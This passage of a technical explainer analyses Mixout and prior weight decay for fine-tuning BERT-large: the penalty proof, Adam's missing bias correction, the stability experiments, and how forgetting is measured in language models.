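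Lower drift is therefore not enough to show that Mixout pulls weights back. Lee and colleagues' handwriting experiment, where drift fell as p rose, also used Adam. The comparison with dropout is better evidence, since dropout blocks gradients in the same way, yet drift rose with p under dropout.

### The proof that Mixout penalises drift

Mixout pulls w toward u through the spread of its mixtures. The mixtures average to w, but they spread more widely around it the further w is from u. In a bowl-shaped loss, more spread raises the average loss, so training can lower the average loss by moving w closer to u.

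Lee and colleagues make this precise in their Theorem 1. They assume that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount m > 0 in every direction and at every point. Formally, for any two settings of the weights x and y,

L(y) ≥ L(x) + ∇L(x)·(y − x) + (m/2)‖y − x‖²

The right-hand side is a quadratic with curvature m that equals the loss at x and never exceeds it. The proof has four steps.

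**Step 1.** Put x = w and y = Φ, then average over all possible masks, writing E for the average:

E L(Φ) ≥ L(w) + ∇L(w)·E[Φ − w] + (m/2) E‖Φ − w‖²

**Step 2.** The average of M is 1 − p, so the average of Φ is u + (w − u) = w. The middle term is therefore zero. Without the subtraction of pu, the average would not be w.

**Step 3.** For a single weight i,

Φᵢ − wᵢ = (wᵢ − uᵢ)(Mᵢ − (1 − p))/(1 − p)

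The variance of Mᵢ is p(1 − p). The average of the squared difference is therefore

E(Φᵢ − wᵢ)² = (wᵢ − uᵢ)² × p(1 − p)/(1 − p)² = (wᵢ − uᵢ)² × p/(1 − p)

For the weight in the example, this is 0.16 × 4 = 0.64. Calculating it directly from the weight's two possible values gives the same result: 0.2 × 1.6² + 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.64.

**Step 4.** Adding up over all the weights gives E‖Φ − w‖² = ‖w − u‖² × p/(1 − p), and so

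E L(Φ) ≥ L(w) + (mp / (2(1 − p))) ‖w − u‖²

The last term has the same form as the penalty in prior weight decay, (λ/2)‖w − u‖², with λ = mp/(1 − p). The coefficient λ is zero at p = 0 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The table also gives the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the mixture and w, which is √(p/(1 − p)) times the drift.

| Mix probability p | Penalty coefficient mp/(1 − p) | Typical distance of the mixture from w |
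|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11m | 0.33 × drift |
| 0.7 | 2.33m | 1.53 × drift |
| 0.9 | 9m | 3 × drift |

The proof uses only the mean and variance of each mask value, so masking whole neurons gives the same coefficient as masking individual weights. The theorem also covers masks with values other than zero and one, such as the Gaussian noise in some variants of dropout. For a mask with mean μ and variance σ², the coefficient is mσ²/μ². If the developer applies Mixout to only some layers, the penalty covers only the drift of those layers.

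### Limits of the theorem

The theorem gives a lower bound on the quantity that Mixout minimises. A lower bound alone does not show where a function's minimum lies, so Lee and colleagues base their argument on cases where the bound is tight. They write that it is exact when the loss is quadratic, but the quadratic must also have the same curvature m in every direction. If its curvatures differ, m is the smallest of them, and the true penalty along the steeper directions is larger than the bound implies.

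A deep network's loss does not have the single lowest point that strong convexity implies. Swapping two hidden neurons along with all their connections gives different weights with identical outputs and the same loss, so there are many lowest points.

A convex loss would not be enough to make the bound useful for a model of BERT's size. Even a least-squares model with BERT-large's 340 million weights and RTE's 2,500 training examples would have directions in which the weights can move without changing any training prediction. The loss is flat along these directions, so m is zero, and the theorem shows only that the average loss over mixtures is at least L(w).

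A local version of the argument is more useful for deep networks. If the loss looks roughly like a bowl around the current w, and each weight has its own mask, then

E L(Φ) ≈ L(w) + (p / (2(1 − p))) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ(wᵢ − uᵢ)²

where Hᵢᵢ is the loss's curvature when only weight i changes. This no longer needs convexity, but it has weaknesses of its own. Where Hᵢᵢ is negative, the term lowers the average loss as the weight drifts, and so pushes it *away* from the anchor. The approximation also has to hold as far out as the mixtures reach, which at p = 0.9 is typically three times the drift. Fine-tuning on a small dataset moves the weights very little, so it may well hold there. The theorem gives no guarantee of it.

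### Where the weights settle on a quadratic loss

For a quadratic loss, the exact solution follows from Lee and colleagues' formula in a few lines of algebra, though they do not include the derivation.

Take the same one-weight bowl, (h/2)(w − a)², as for prior weight decay. The mixed weight has mean w and variance (w − u)² × p/(1 − p), so the average loss is

(h/2)(w − a)² + (h/2)(p/(1 − p))(w − u)²

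Its slope is zero when (w − a) + (p/(1 − p))(w − u) = 0, which gives

w = (1 − p)a + pu

The curvature h multiplies both terms and cancels, so the weight moves a fraction 1 − p of the way from the anchor to the new optimum. Under prior weight decay, the fraction was h/(h + λ), which increases with curvature.

The earlier example had u = 2 and a = 4, with one steep weight and one flat weight.

| Method | Steep weight (h = 9) | Flat weight (h = 0.25) |
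|---|---|---|
| Prior weight decay, λ = 1 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Mixout, p = 0.1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Mixout, p = 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A single value of p can match prior weight decay on one of these weights but not on both. A value that holds the flat weight at 2.4 also holds the steep weight at 2.4, which raises the new task's loss by 11.5 in the steep direction. Prior weight decay raises it by only 0.18.

Whether this is a disadvantage of Mixout depends on what the developer wants to keep. In directions where both tasks have steep losses but different optima, Mixout holds the weights back as much as in any other direction, whereas prior weight decay gives the old task little protection. But a small dataset constrains the weights least in flat directions, so the new optimum along them is mostly noise. Prior weight decay suppresses this noise more strongly than movement in other directions, while Mixout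 does not.

The point (1 − p)a + pu is a weighted average of the new optimum and the anchor. On this loss, a developer could reach it faster than with Mixout by fine-tuning without a regulariser and then averaging the result with the pretrained weights, a technique known as WiSE-FT. Any advantage Mixout has over averaging must come from how real networks differ from the example, such as the curved path that training takes or the disturbance that the masks cause along the way.

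### When the weights interact

The example assumes that each weight affects the loss independently. This doesn't limit the result for prior weight decay, because its formula holds along the axes of a bowl-shaped loss, whichever way they point. Mixout's masks act on individual weights or neurons, so its behaviour depends on how the weights combine to affect the loss.

Suppose two weights each have curvature 1 but have largely the same effect, so that the loss is steep when they move together (curvature 1.9) and nearly flat when they move in opposite directions (curvature 0.1). With a separate mask for each weight and p = 0.5, the penalty term is ½‖w − u‖², the same as prior weight decay with λ = 1. The weights then move 66% of the way (1.9/2.9) along the steep direction and 9% (0.1/1.1) along the flat one, instead of 50% along both.

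In general, Mixout on a quadratic loss behaves like prior weight decay applied after rescaling each weight by its own curvature. This evens out differences in curvature between individual weights, but not between directions that combine several weights. Weights in a neural network interact heavily, so the two methods probably differ less in practice than the one-weight formula suggests.

### The least-squares test

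Lee and colleagues checked their theorem on a problem where its assumptions hold. They generated noisy points from a straight line, picked a different line at random as the anchor, and fitted a slope and an intercept using Mixout with p = 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. As p increased, the fitted line moved from the true line toward the anchor line.

The derivation also predicts the size of the pull. If the inputs average zero, the slope and intercept do not interact, and each should lie 30% of the way from its ordinary least-squares value to the anchor value at p = 0.3, and 90% of the way at p = 0.9. Lee and colleagues plot the fitted lines but do not report these fractions, so their test confirms the direction of the pull but not its size.

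The test also does not distinguish Mixout from prior weight decay, which would likewise bring the line closer to the anchor as λ increased. Giving the inputs a variance of 9 would separate them, because the loss would then have a curvature of 9 for the slope and 1 for the intercept. Under prior weight decay with λ = 1, the slope would move 90% of the way from the anchor to the data's optimum and the intercept 50%, whereas under Mixout with p = 0.5 both would move 50%.

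### What "adaptive" means

Lee and colleagues call Mixout an adaptive penalty, and they credit this for its better average results than prior weight decay on BERT. Prior weight decay uses a fixed λ, whereas Mixout multiplies the penalty on each weight by the curvature of the loss, which differs from weight to weight and changes during training. This adaptation appears only in the local version of the theorem, through Hᵢᵢ, because the theorem itself uses a single constant m for the whole loss.

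Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, had already worked out what this means for dropout, the case u = 0. They studied simple models with one layer of weights, including logistic regression, which predicts the probability q of a yes-or-no answer. There, the dropout penalty is approximately

(p / (2(1 − p))) Σ q(1 − q) xⱼ²wⱼ²

summed over all training examples and all inputs xⱼ. Replacing wⱼ with wⱼ − uⱼ gives the penalty for Mixout.

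The factor q(1 − q) shrinks as the model becomes more confident, from 0.25 when it is undecided to 0.0099 when it is 99% sure. Mixout's pull therefore weakens as fine-tuning fits the training examples. The gradient from those examples weakens too, so the two stay roughly in proportion, whereas prior weight decay keeps pulling at full strength. Wager and colleagues found the approximation accurate for most of a training run, but it tends to underestimate the penalty once predictions become very confident.

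Because of the factor xⱼ², a weight is penalised only on examples where its input is active, so a weight for a rare but informative input can grow large with little penalty. Wager and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 50 informative inputs, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 uninformative inputs that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout reached 73% accuracy on test cases where an informative input was active, compared with 66% for an ordinary squared penalty. On all test cases, the accuracies were 55% and 53%. By the same reasoning, Mixout should let a connection that matters for only a few examples drift further than prior weight decay would. However, the experiment used an anchor of zero and a model without hidden layers.

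Elastic weight consolidation also pulls some weights back more strongly than others, but it sets the strength for each weight using Fisher information from the old task. Mixout's pull varies with the curvature of the new task's loss, so it does not specifically protect the weights that mattered for the old task.

### Training cost

Fine-tuning BERT-large on RTE took Lee and colleagues about 843 seconds with Mixout, 32.5% longer than the 636 seconds with dropout. They attribute the difference to the extra computation with the pretrained weights, and consider the added time acceptable because fewer runs fail with Mixout. The deployed model takes the same compute to run as any other fine-tuned copy.

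Like prior weight decay, Mixout needs a second copy of the weights during training. A straightforward implementation such as Roller's also builds the mixed weights as a separate set and must keep them in memory until it has computed the gradients. The mask takes up memory too if each weight has its own mask value, though a mask with one value per neuron is far smaller.

In principle, Mixout could reduce the computation and memory needed for training, because replaced weights need no gradient. A training step consists of three calculations of similar size: the forward pass, the gradients passed back from layer to layer, and the gradients of the weights. At p = 0.9, the program could skip 90% of the weight-gradient calculation. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues estimate in *High-Rate Mixout* that this would cut the number of operations per step by 31% and the memory for weight gradients by 90%.

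Standard implementations of Mixout save no memory or computation because they compute and store all the gradients and then set most of them to zero, as Aminbeidokhti and colleagues explain in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning*. The paper introduces a variant with special code that handles only the active weights. On a mid-sized image model with 10% of the weights active, this variant reduced memory from 3.2 to 2.6 gigabytes and operations by about a third compared with ordinary fine-tuning. However, each step took 123 milliseconds instead of 70, because graphics processors handle scattered weights much less efficiently than full matrices.

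## Do these methods make fine-tuning more stable?

In the experiments that introduced Mixout, it sharply reduced the number of failed runs in fine-tuning BERT-large on small datasets, but prior weight decay did not. Later work traced most of those failures to an omission in the optimiser. With a corrected optimiser, plain fine-tuning is fairly stable, so neither method can improve stability much.

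### Twenty runs on each of four tasks

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. One was RTE, which has about 2,500 training examples. In the other three, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC, 3,700 examples), how similar two sentences are (STS-B, 5,800), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA, 8,600). Other researchers had found BERT-large unstable on all four.

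Each setting had 20 training runs, each with a different random seed and three passes through the data. The baseline was BERT's standard recipe, with a dropout probability of 0.1 and ordinary weight decay of 0.01. The other settings replaced both with Mixout or prior weight decay.

The table gives the mean score over 20 runs, with the best run in brackets. RTE scores are accuracies, and guessing scores about 53. MRPC scores are F1, which penalises both missed and false matches, and a model that always answers "yes" scores about 81. CoLA and STS-B scores are correlations with the right answers, multiplied by 100, so chance is 0.

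| Regulariser | RTE | CoLA | MRPC | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout and ordinary decay | 56.5 (73.6) | 38.8 (63.3) | 83.4 (90.4) | 82.4 (90.3) |
| Prior decay, λ = 0.01 | 56.3 (71.5) | 41.9 (65.6) | 86.2 (91.6) | 85.4 (90.5) |
| Prior decay, λ = 0.04 | 51.5 (70.8) | 35.4 (64.7) | 85.8 (91.5) | 80.7 (90.6) |
| Prior decay, λ = 0.07 | 57.0 (70.4) | 48.1 (63.9) | 85.8 (91.0) | 89.6 (90.3) |
| Prior decay, λ = 0.10 | 54.6 (71.1) | 45.6 (63.8) | 84.2 (91.8) | 84.3 (90.1) |
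| Mixout, p = 0.7 | 61.6 (74.0) | 57.4 (62.1) | 87.1 (91.1) | 89.6 (90.3) |
| Mixout, p = 0.8 | 64.0 (74.0) | 57.9 (63.8) | 89.0 (90.7) | 89.4 (90.3) |
| Mixout, p = 0.9 | 64.3 (73.3) | 55.2 (63.4) | 88.2 (91.4) | 89.4 (90.0) |

Mixout raised the mean score on every task, most of all on CoLA. Prior weight decay usually raised it too, but by less. On RTE, three of its four settings did worse than the baseline.

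On CoLA, 7 of the 20 baseline runs failed, compared with 6 under prior weight decay (λ = 0.01) and 1 under Mixout (p = 0.7). These failures account for almost all of the difference in mean score. A failed CoLA run scores about zero, so the runs that worked must have had similar averages of 59.7 for the baseline, 59.9 for prior weight decay and 60.4 for Mixout.

Twenty runs is a small sample for comparing failure rates. If two recipes were equally likely to fail, a gap as wide as 7 failures against 1 would still occur about 4% of the time. However, the differences on the other tasks are in the same direction. On STS-B, two baseline runs failed, compared with one under prior weight decay and none under Mixout.

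The means for prior weight decay fluctuate as λ increases. On CoLA they go from 41.9 to 35.4, then 48.1, then 45.6. One extra failed run in 20 lowers the CoLA mean by about three points, so a few unlucky seeds could produce the whole pattern, especially if the pull toward the earlier model was as weak as it would be under decoupled decay.

Prior weight decay's best run scored higher than Mixout's best run on MRPC, CoLA and STS-B, and lower on RTE. Prior weight decay had more chances at a high score, with 80 runs across its four settings against 60 for Mixout. Even so, a developer who can train 20 models and keep the best one would have gained little from Mixout on three of the four tasks.

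Lee and colleagues also combined the two methods, adding prior weight decay of 0.01 to Mixout. The combination had the highest mean on RTE (65.3 at p = 0.7), CoLA (58.3 at p = 0.8) and STS-B (89.7 at p = 0.8). On CoLA at p = 0.7, however, it had more failed runs than Mixout alone and a lower mean (51.9 compared with 57.4).

### The mix probability, the output layer and a larger dataset

To see how much mixing is useful, Lee and colleagues tried ten values of p on RTE, from 0 to 0.9, with 20 runs each and no weight decay. The mean score rose with p under Mixout but fell under dropout. Below p = 0.4, Mixout was no better than light dropout, but from 0.7 to 0.9 it beat every dropout setting and had far fewer failed runs. They chose the values for their main experiments from this sweep, which slightly inflates Mixout's RTE scores in the table.

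The main experiments left the new output layer unregularised. In a further test, Lee and colleagues kept Mixout at 0.7 on the pretrained layers and varied how they regularised the output layer.

| Output layer | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 61.6 | 87.1 | 57.4 | 89.6 |
| Mixout toward its random starting weights | 66.5 | 88.1 | 58.7 | 89.7 |
| Dropout, 0.7 | 57.2 | 85.9 | 48.9 | 89.2 |

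The gap between the last two rows surprised the researchers because the layer's starting weights are close to zero, so mixing them in should resemble dropout. They suggest that the distance from zero still matters because the layer has 2,048 weights, which together are about 0.9 from zero when each has a standard deviation of 0.02.

The five-point gain on RTE also shows that Mixout can help without preserving knowledge from pretraining, since a random output layer holds none.

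On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with more than 60,000 training examples, the benefit disappeared. Mixout with prior weight decay averaged 93.5 over 20 runs, and the standard recipe averaged 93.4. Fine-tuning BERT-large on datasets of that size was already stable.

### The step missing from BERT's optimiser

Zhang and colleagues found a simpler cause for the failures. The version of Adam released with BERT leaves out bias correction, a step in the original algorithm. Several popular software libraries copied this version, and Lee and colleagues used it too.

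In Adam's update, η·m/√v, the running averages m (of the gradient g) and v (of its square) both start at zero. At the usual settings, each step changes them as follows:

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

After the first step, m is a tenth of the gradient g, and v is a thousandth of its square. Both averages are too small because they start at zero. The original algorithm corrects for this at step t by dividing m by 1 − 0.9^t and v by 1 − 0.999^t. At the first step these divisors are 0.1 and 0.001, so the corrected averages are g and g², and the weight moves by η.

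Without the correction, the first move is

η × 0.1g / √(0.001g²) = η × 0.1/0.0316 ≈ 3.16η

in the direction of g. The step is more than three times too large because m is ten times too small, while √v, which divides it, is about 32 times too small.

Without bias correction, Adam's update at step t is larger than the corrected update by a factor of (1 − 0.9^t)/√(1 − 0.999^t). This factor grows at first because m, the running average of the gradients, recovers from its zero initialisation within a few dozen steps, while v, the running average of the squared gradients, takes thousands.

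| Step | Uncorrected step ÷ corrected step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 |
| 12 | 6.6 (the peak) |
| 23 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 3.2 |
| 235 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |

This factor is the same for every weight and every dataset, so leaving out the correction amounts to using a higher learning rate early in the run. BERT's recipe raises the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, which offsets some of the excess. On RTE, however, this warm-up ends at about step 23, when the nominal learning rate is 0.00002 but the weights move as if it were 0.00012. The steps are still more than twice the intended size when the run ends, at about step 235.

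In a long run, the correction factor is close to 1 for nearly all of the steps. MNLI, another GLUE task, has 392,000 examples, and three passes through it take more than 36,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy on MNLI of 86.0% without the correction and 85.9% with it. Omitting the correction therefore explains a pattern that researchers had attributed to dataset size.

On the four small tasks, they trained 50 models with each version of Adam. The correction greatly narrowed the spread of results on all four, and training loss fell faster. On RTE, nearly half of the uncorrected runs had failed, but with the correction a developer could expect a good model from five or ten attempts.

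### Both methods with the correction restored

Zhang and colleagues then retested Mixout, prior weight decay and several other remedies with the corrected optimiser. They chose p from five values between 0.1 and 0.9, and λ from four values between 0.001 and 1, using average validation scores over 20 seeds. They then scored the chosen settings on separate test data. The table gives the mean, with the standard deviation in brackets.

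| Method | RTE | MRPC | STS-B | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 69.5 (2.5) | 90.8 (1.3) | 89.0 (0.6) | 63.0 (1.5) |
| Ordinary weight decay | 69.5 (2.5) | 90.8 (1.3) | 89.0 (0.6) | 63.0 (1.5) |
| Prior weight decay | 69.6 (2.1) | 90.8 (1.3) | 89.0 (0.5) | 63.4 (1.5) |
| Mixout | 71.3 (1.4) | 90.4 (1.4) | 89.2 (0.4) | 61.6 (1.7) |
| Lower learning rates in lower layers | 69.7 (3.2) | 91.3 (1.1) | 89.2 (0.4) | 63.0 (2.5) |
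| Random restart of top layers | 72.6 (1.6) | 91.4 (0.8) | 89.4 (0.2) | 64.2 (1.6) |
| Longer training | 72.3 (1.9) | 91.0 (1.3) | 89.6 (0.3) | 62.4 (1.7) |
| Fine-tuning on MNLI first | 81.8 (1.7) | 91.8 (1.0) | 89.2 (0.3) | 63.9 (1.8) |

With the corrected optimiser, standard fine-tuning averages 69.5 on RTE and 63.0 on CoLA. The best Mixout settings averaged 64.3 and 57.9 with the uncorrected optimiser. The two sets of figures come from different splits of the data, so they are not strictly comparable, but gaps of about five points suggest that correcting the optimiser helped more than Mixout did.

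Mixout's remaining effect depends on the task. It raised scores by 1.8 points on RTE and lowered them by 1.4 on CoLA, and each difference is almost three times its standard error. The RTE test set has only 139 examples, so 1.8 points is two or three more correct answers per model. Mixout also reduced the spread between seeds on RTE and STS-B, but increased it slightly on the other two tasks.

Prior weight decay made no noticeable difference, but even its strongest setting was probably too weak for a fair test.

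Zhang and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights in up to six of BERT-large's 24 layers, the ones nearest the output, with random numbers before fine-tuning. Average scores rose on all four tasks. They concluded that these layers had become too specialised in predicting missing words to be a good starting point. The result casts some doubt on the view that staying close to the pretrained model is what makes fine-tuning stable, because Mixout and prior weight decay, as normally applied, pull those same layers back toward their pretrained values.

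### Why Mixout might help a faulty optimiser

Zhang and colleagues suggest that methods such as Mixout had been easing a difficulty that the missing correction created. Mixout could do this by shrinking Adam's average step, which falls as p rises and is about a third of its usual size at p = 0.9. At that setting, steps that would have been six times too large at the end of warm-up would be about twice too large.

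This would explain why Mixout worked better at high p and helped even on a random output layer. It would also explain why prior weight decay, which does not shrink the steps driven by the loss, prevented hardly any failures.

Smaller steps are probably only part of the explanation. Dropout blocks gradients in the same way, yet results got worse as its probability rose. But a dropout probability of 0.8 also disables most of the network at every step, whereas Mixout substitutes the pretrained weights. Those weights may matter mainly because they let a developer block most of the gradients without breaking the model.

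### What happens inside a failed run

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) also identified the missing correction, at about the same time as Zhang and colleagues. They then tested Lee and colleagues' explanation that Mixout works because it prevents catastrophic forgetting.

"On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT" measured how well three failed and three successful RTE models could still do BERT's original task of filling in missing words. The failed models had forgotten much more, but restoring the pretrained weights in roughly the top 10 of the 24 layers was often enough to recover the ability. The successful models had forgotten a little in the same layers.

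The failed models had also learned nothing about RTE. Their training loss stayed near 0.69 (ln 2), the loss of a model that gives "yes" and "no" equal probability. In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old task by learning a new one, but these models hadn't learned the new one. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the failure to train had caused the forgetting.

They then compared the gradients in a failed run and a successful one. In the failed run, the gradients were sizeable in the top layers but almost vanished in the lower ones. The successful run also began with small gradients, but they started to grow after about 70 steps and ended nearly a hundred times larger than in the failed run. When gradients vanish in the lower layers, training can no longer adjust most of the network but keeps changing the top layers, where the forgetting appeared.

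Small datasets were not the cause of the instability either. Mosbach and colleagues cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI (a larger GLUE task about questions and answers) to 1,000 training examples each. With three passes through the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many steps as on the full datasets, only one of 25 runs failed on CoLA and none on the other two. These models were less accurate than those trained on the full datasets, but almost as stable.

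Their recommended recipe uses bias correction, a learning rate of 0.00002 and 20 passes through the data instead of three. They compared it with the standard recipe and with Mixout, reporting means and standard deviations.

| Recipe | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, without bias correction | 50.9 (4.5) | 84.0 (3.9) | 45.6 (25.6) |
| Mixout with prior weight decay | 65.3 (7.9) | 87.8 (3.8) | 51.9 (20.9) |
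| Bias correction and 20 passes | 67.3 (2.7) | 90.3 (0.8) | 62.1 (1.8) |

The means in the table's Mixout row match those that Lee and colleagues published for p = 0.7 with prior weight decay, so Mosbach and colleagues apparently did not rerun Mixout with the corrected optimiser. That setting also gave the weakest Mixout result on CoLA. The table therefore shows that a sound fine-tuning recipe beats Mixout on a faulty one. It does not show whether Mixout improves a sound recipe, which Zhang and colleagues tested.

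Training for 20 passes takes almost seven times as many steps as training for three, while Mixout lengthened training on RTE by about a third. Bias correction adds almost no computation. Mosbach and colleagues also found that a smaller learning rate with longer training makes fine-tuning much more stable without bias correction, which is further evidence that oversized early steps were the problem.

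### Later comparisons on BERT-large

Two papers compare both methods with newer ones. Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, proposed adding small random noise near the network's input and penalising any change this causes in the layers above. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Raise a Child in Large Language Model*, proposed Child-Tuning, which updates only some of the weights. Each group found that its own method did best.

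The next table gives the change in mean score relative to plain fine-tuning in each study. The results from Lee and colleagues are for λ = 0.01 and p = 0.8.

| Study | Runs per setting | Method | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (uncorrected Adam) | 20 | Prior decay | −0.2 | +2.8 | +3.1 | +3.0 |
| | | Mixout | +7.5 | +5.6 | +19.1 | +7.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 20 | Prior decay | +0.1 | 0.0 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
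| | | Mixout | +1.8 | −0.4 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| Hua and colleagues | 25 | Prior decay | +0.45 | +0.17 | −0.35 | −0.13 |
| | | Mixout | +1.22 | +0.06 | +2.58 | +0.20 |
| Xu and colleagues | 10 | Prior decay | +1.81 | +0.16 | +0.50 | +0.21 |
| | | Mixout | +1.97 | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.38 |

The large gains disappear where plain fine-tuning already worked. In all three later studies, Mixout still improves results by one to two points on RTE, the smallest of the four datasets. On CoLA, it raises the score in some studies and lowers it in others. The gain of 2.58 is uncertain because Hua and colleagues give the plain CoLA score as 60.54 in one table and 61.56 in another. For prior weight decay, only Xu and colleagues report an improvement of more than half a point on any task.

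Hua and colleagues write that they used Adam without bias correction, yet their plain RTE runs averaged 70.1 with a standard deviation of only 1.8. That is close to what Zhang and colleagues got with the correction and far from the failures that others saw without it. Hua and colleagues started from a different version of BERT-large, pretrained by hiding whole words at a time, which may be easier to fine-tune. Their software may also have applied the correction without their knowing, since Hugging Face's library had made it the default in July 2019.

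Xu and colleagues averaged ten runs and gave no standard deviations, so their results don't directly measure stability. But one version of Child-Tuning is useful to compare with Mixout. At each step, it picks a random 20% to 40% of the weights, scales up their gradients and sets all the other gradients to zero. Mixout at p = 0.6 to 0.8 blocks gradients at the same rate. However, Child-Tuning always runs the network with its current weights, whereas Mixout swaps in some of the old ones.

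Averaged over the four tasks, random Child-Tuning beat plain fine-tuning by 0.87 points and Mixout beat it by 0.84. Random Child-Tuning blocks gradients as Mixout does but has no anchor, so the similar gains suggest that the anchor may contribute little to Mixout's scores on these tasks. Differences this small over ten runs cannot settle the question, but they are consistent with Mixout's benefit coming largely from how it changes the optimiser's steps.

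### Instability that bias correction does not cure

Some models still have failed runs with a corrected optimiser. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four other pretrained models with bias correction, using the settings each model's developers recommended. RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT with the same basic design, averaged 78.2 on RTE with a standard deviation of 12.1. ELECTRA-large averaged 62.1 on CoLA with a standard deviation of 20.4, which is about what two complete failures in 20 runs would produce.

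Higher learning rates bring the failures back too. In *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, Du and Nguyen (2023) used corrected Adam and raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 for BERT-large and to 0.00003 for RoBERTa-large. Between 9 and 13 of the 20 runs in each group failed. Mixout might well prevent some of these failures, but a fair test would have to compare it with lowering the learning rate, which is easier.

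Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, found that instability was still a problem for RoBERTa-large. With plain fine-tuning, the standard deviation across ten seeds averaged 11.1 points over six tasks. They argue that learning stalls because the gradients from examples the model already classifies correctly cancel those from examples it gets wrong. Their method scales down the gradients from the correctly classified examples and does not pull the weights back toward an earlier model. It reduced the average standard deviation to 1.4 points and raised average accuracy from 78.7% to 85.8%.

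In the same experiments, Hua and colleagues' method reduced the standard deviation only from 11.1 to 10.2, although it had beaten both Mixout and prior weight decay on BERT-large. Methods may therefore rank differently on different models.

A low standard deviation can also mislead, because runs that all fail get similar scores. In Bui and Wang's results, one method that adds noise to the weights had a standard deviation of zero on COPA, a two-choice reasoning task, because every run scored 55.0%, close to chance. For the same reason, the standard recipe seems steadier than Mixout on RTE in the comparison by Mosbach and colleagues. The recipe's mean score there was 50.9, lower than guessing would give.

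Two runs can also have the same accuracy but give different predictions for individual examples. Du and Nguyen reassessed Mixout, prior weight decay and two other remedies using seven measures of instability, some based on the models' predictions and some on their internal activity. The measures did not always agree, and they diverged more when the models were more stable, so which method is more stable under a sound optimiser depends partly on the measure.

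*Fighting Randomness with Randomness* (2024) reports that training several models and combining their predictions is the most effective known way to reduce variation between seeds, but that it requires much more computation than the other remedies. It also notes that few researchers have tried to reduce instability in most of the fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of weights.

The direct comparisons of Mixout and prior weight decay described here all use BERT-large, which reads a whole text and outputs a label. Most current language models are decoders, which write text one piece at a time. A developer who fine-tunes a decoder to write text usually keeps its pretrained output layer, which avoids the randomness that a new output layer added in the BERT experiments. Results still vary with the seed, as the small Llama model's harmfulness scores did, but the variation is among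 runs that all learned something. On BERT-large, Mixout clearly helped prevent runs that learned nothing, but its effect on the variation between working models was small and inconsistent.

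## Do these methods reduce forgetting in language models?

A strong enough pull toward the old weights can prevent some forgetting, as Luo and colleagues found with small transformers trained for millions of steps. There is much less evidence from ordinary fine-tuning of practical language models. Few studies include such a pull, and most of these do not check whether a lower learning rate or a shorter run would have prevented as much forgetting. Comparisons of the same training recipe with and without a penalty have also produced conflicting results. In one recent study, pulling important weights back kept the loss on general text lower, while in another, penalising changes in the model's outputs made no difference.

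### How to measure forgetting

The most common approach is to test older abilities before and after fine-tuning. *MoFO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on mathematics problems, then tested it on commonsense questions, programming and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model's average score on the three fell from 43.9 to 38.3. Such tests measure abilities that users care about, but they can miss losses in abilities they don't cover.

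Researchers also measure the loss on general text. They usually report it as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (a word or part of a word). A model with a perplexity of 5 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. Perplexity is sensitive to small changes but does not show which abilities changed. The original pretraining text is often private, so researchers need a substitute. For Llama-2, Chen and colleagues used RedPajama, an open collection.

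An average score can hide a lot of forgetting, because a model that loses 50 correct answers and gains 50 others keeps the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare answers question by question. They count a change from right to wrong as forgetting and a change from wrong to right as backward transfer.

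On multiple-choice tests, some of these changes are luck. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the k options at random. Wrong guesses are then k − 1 times as common as lucky ones, so a model with accuracy a gets

x = (1 − a)/(k − 1)

of the questions right by luck. With four options and 80% accuracy, x is 6.7%. The model therefore knew 73.3% of the answers, which is also the most it could forget. To estimate how many right-to-wrong changes are luck, Harmon and colleagues multiply x by the share of questions the model gets wrong after training. Suppose accuracy falls to 70% and no answer improves. Raw forgetting is 10%, the correction is 0.067 × 0.30 = 2%, and 8% remains. (Their own worked example gives about 6%, which does not match their formula.)

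This correction is probably too small. A model will mostly guess again on the questions it guessed at before, and a fresh guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time, not 30%. If a model scored 80% both times and its knowledge had not changed, new guesses would turn 5% of its answers from right to wrong. The correction would remove only 1.3 of those 5 percentage points.

Harmon and colleagues applied their measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training method. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow users' requests, caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. It also improved performance in mathematics. Larger models tended to forget less. Forgetting was far greater in many earlier experiments, including some that trained a model on one narrow task after another, so how much forgetting could be prevented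 by pulling weights back toward the earlier model depends heavily on the training method.

A wrong answer does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues describe a model specialised in programming that, when asked who was president of the United States, may add code after its answer, which makes the answer hard to extract. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

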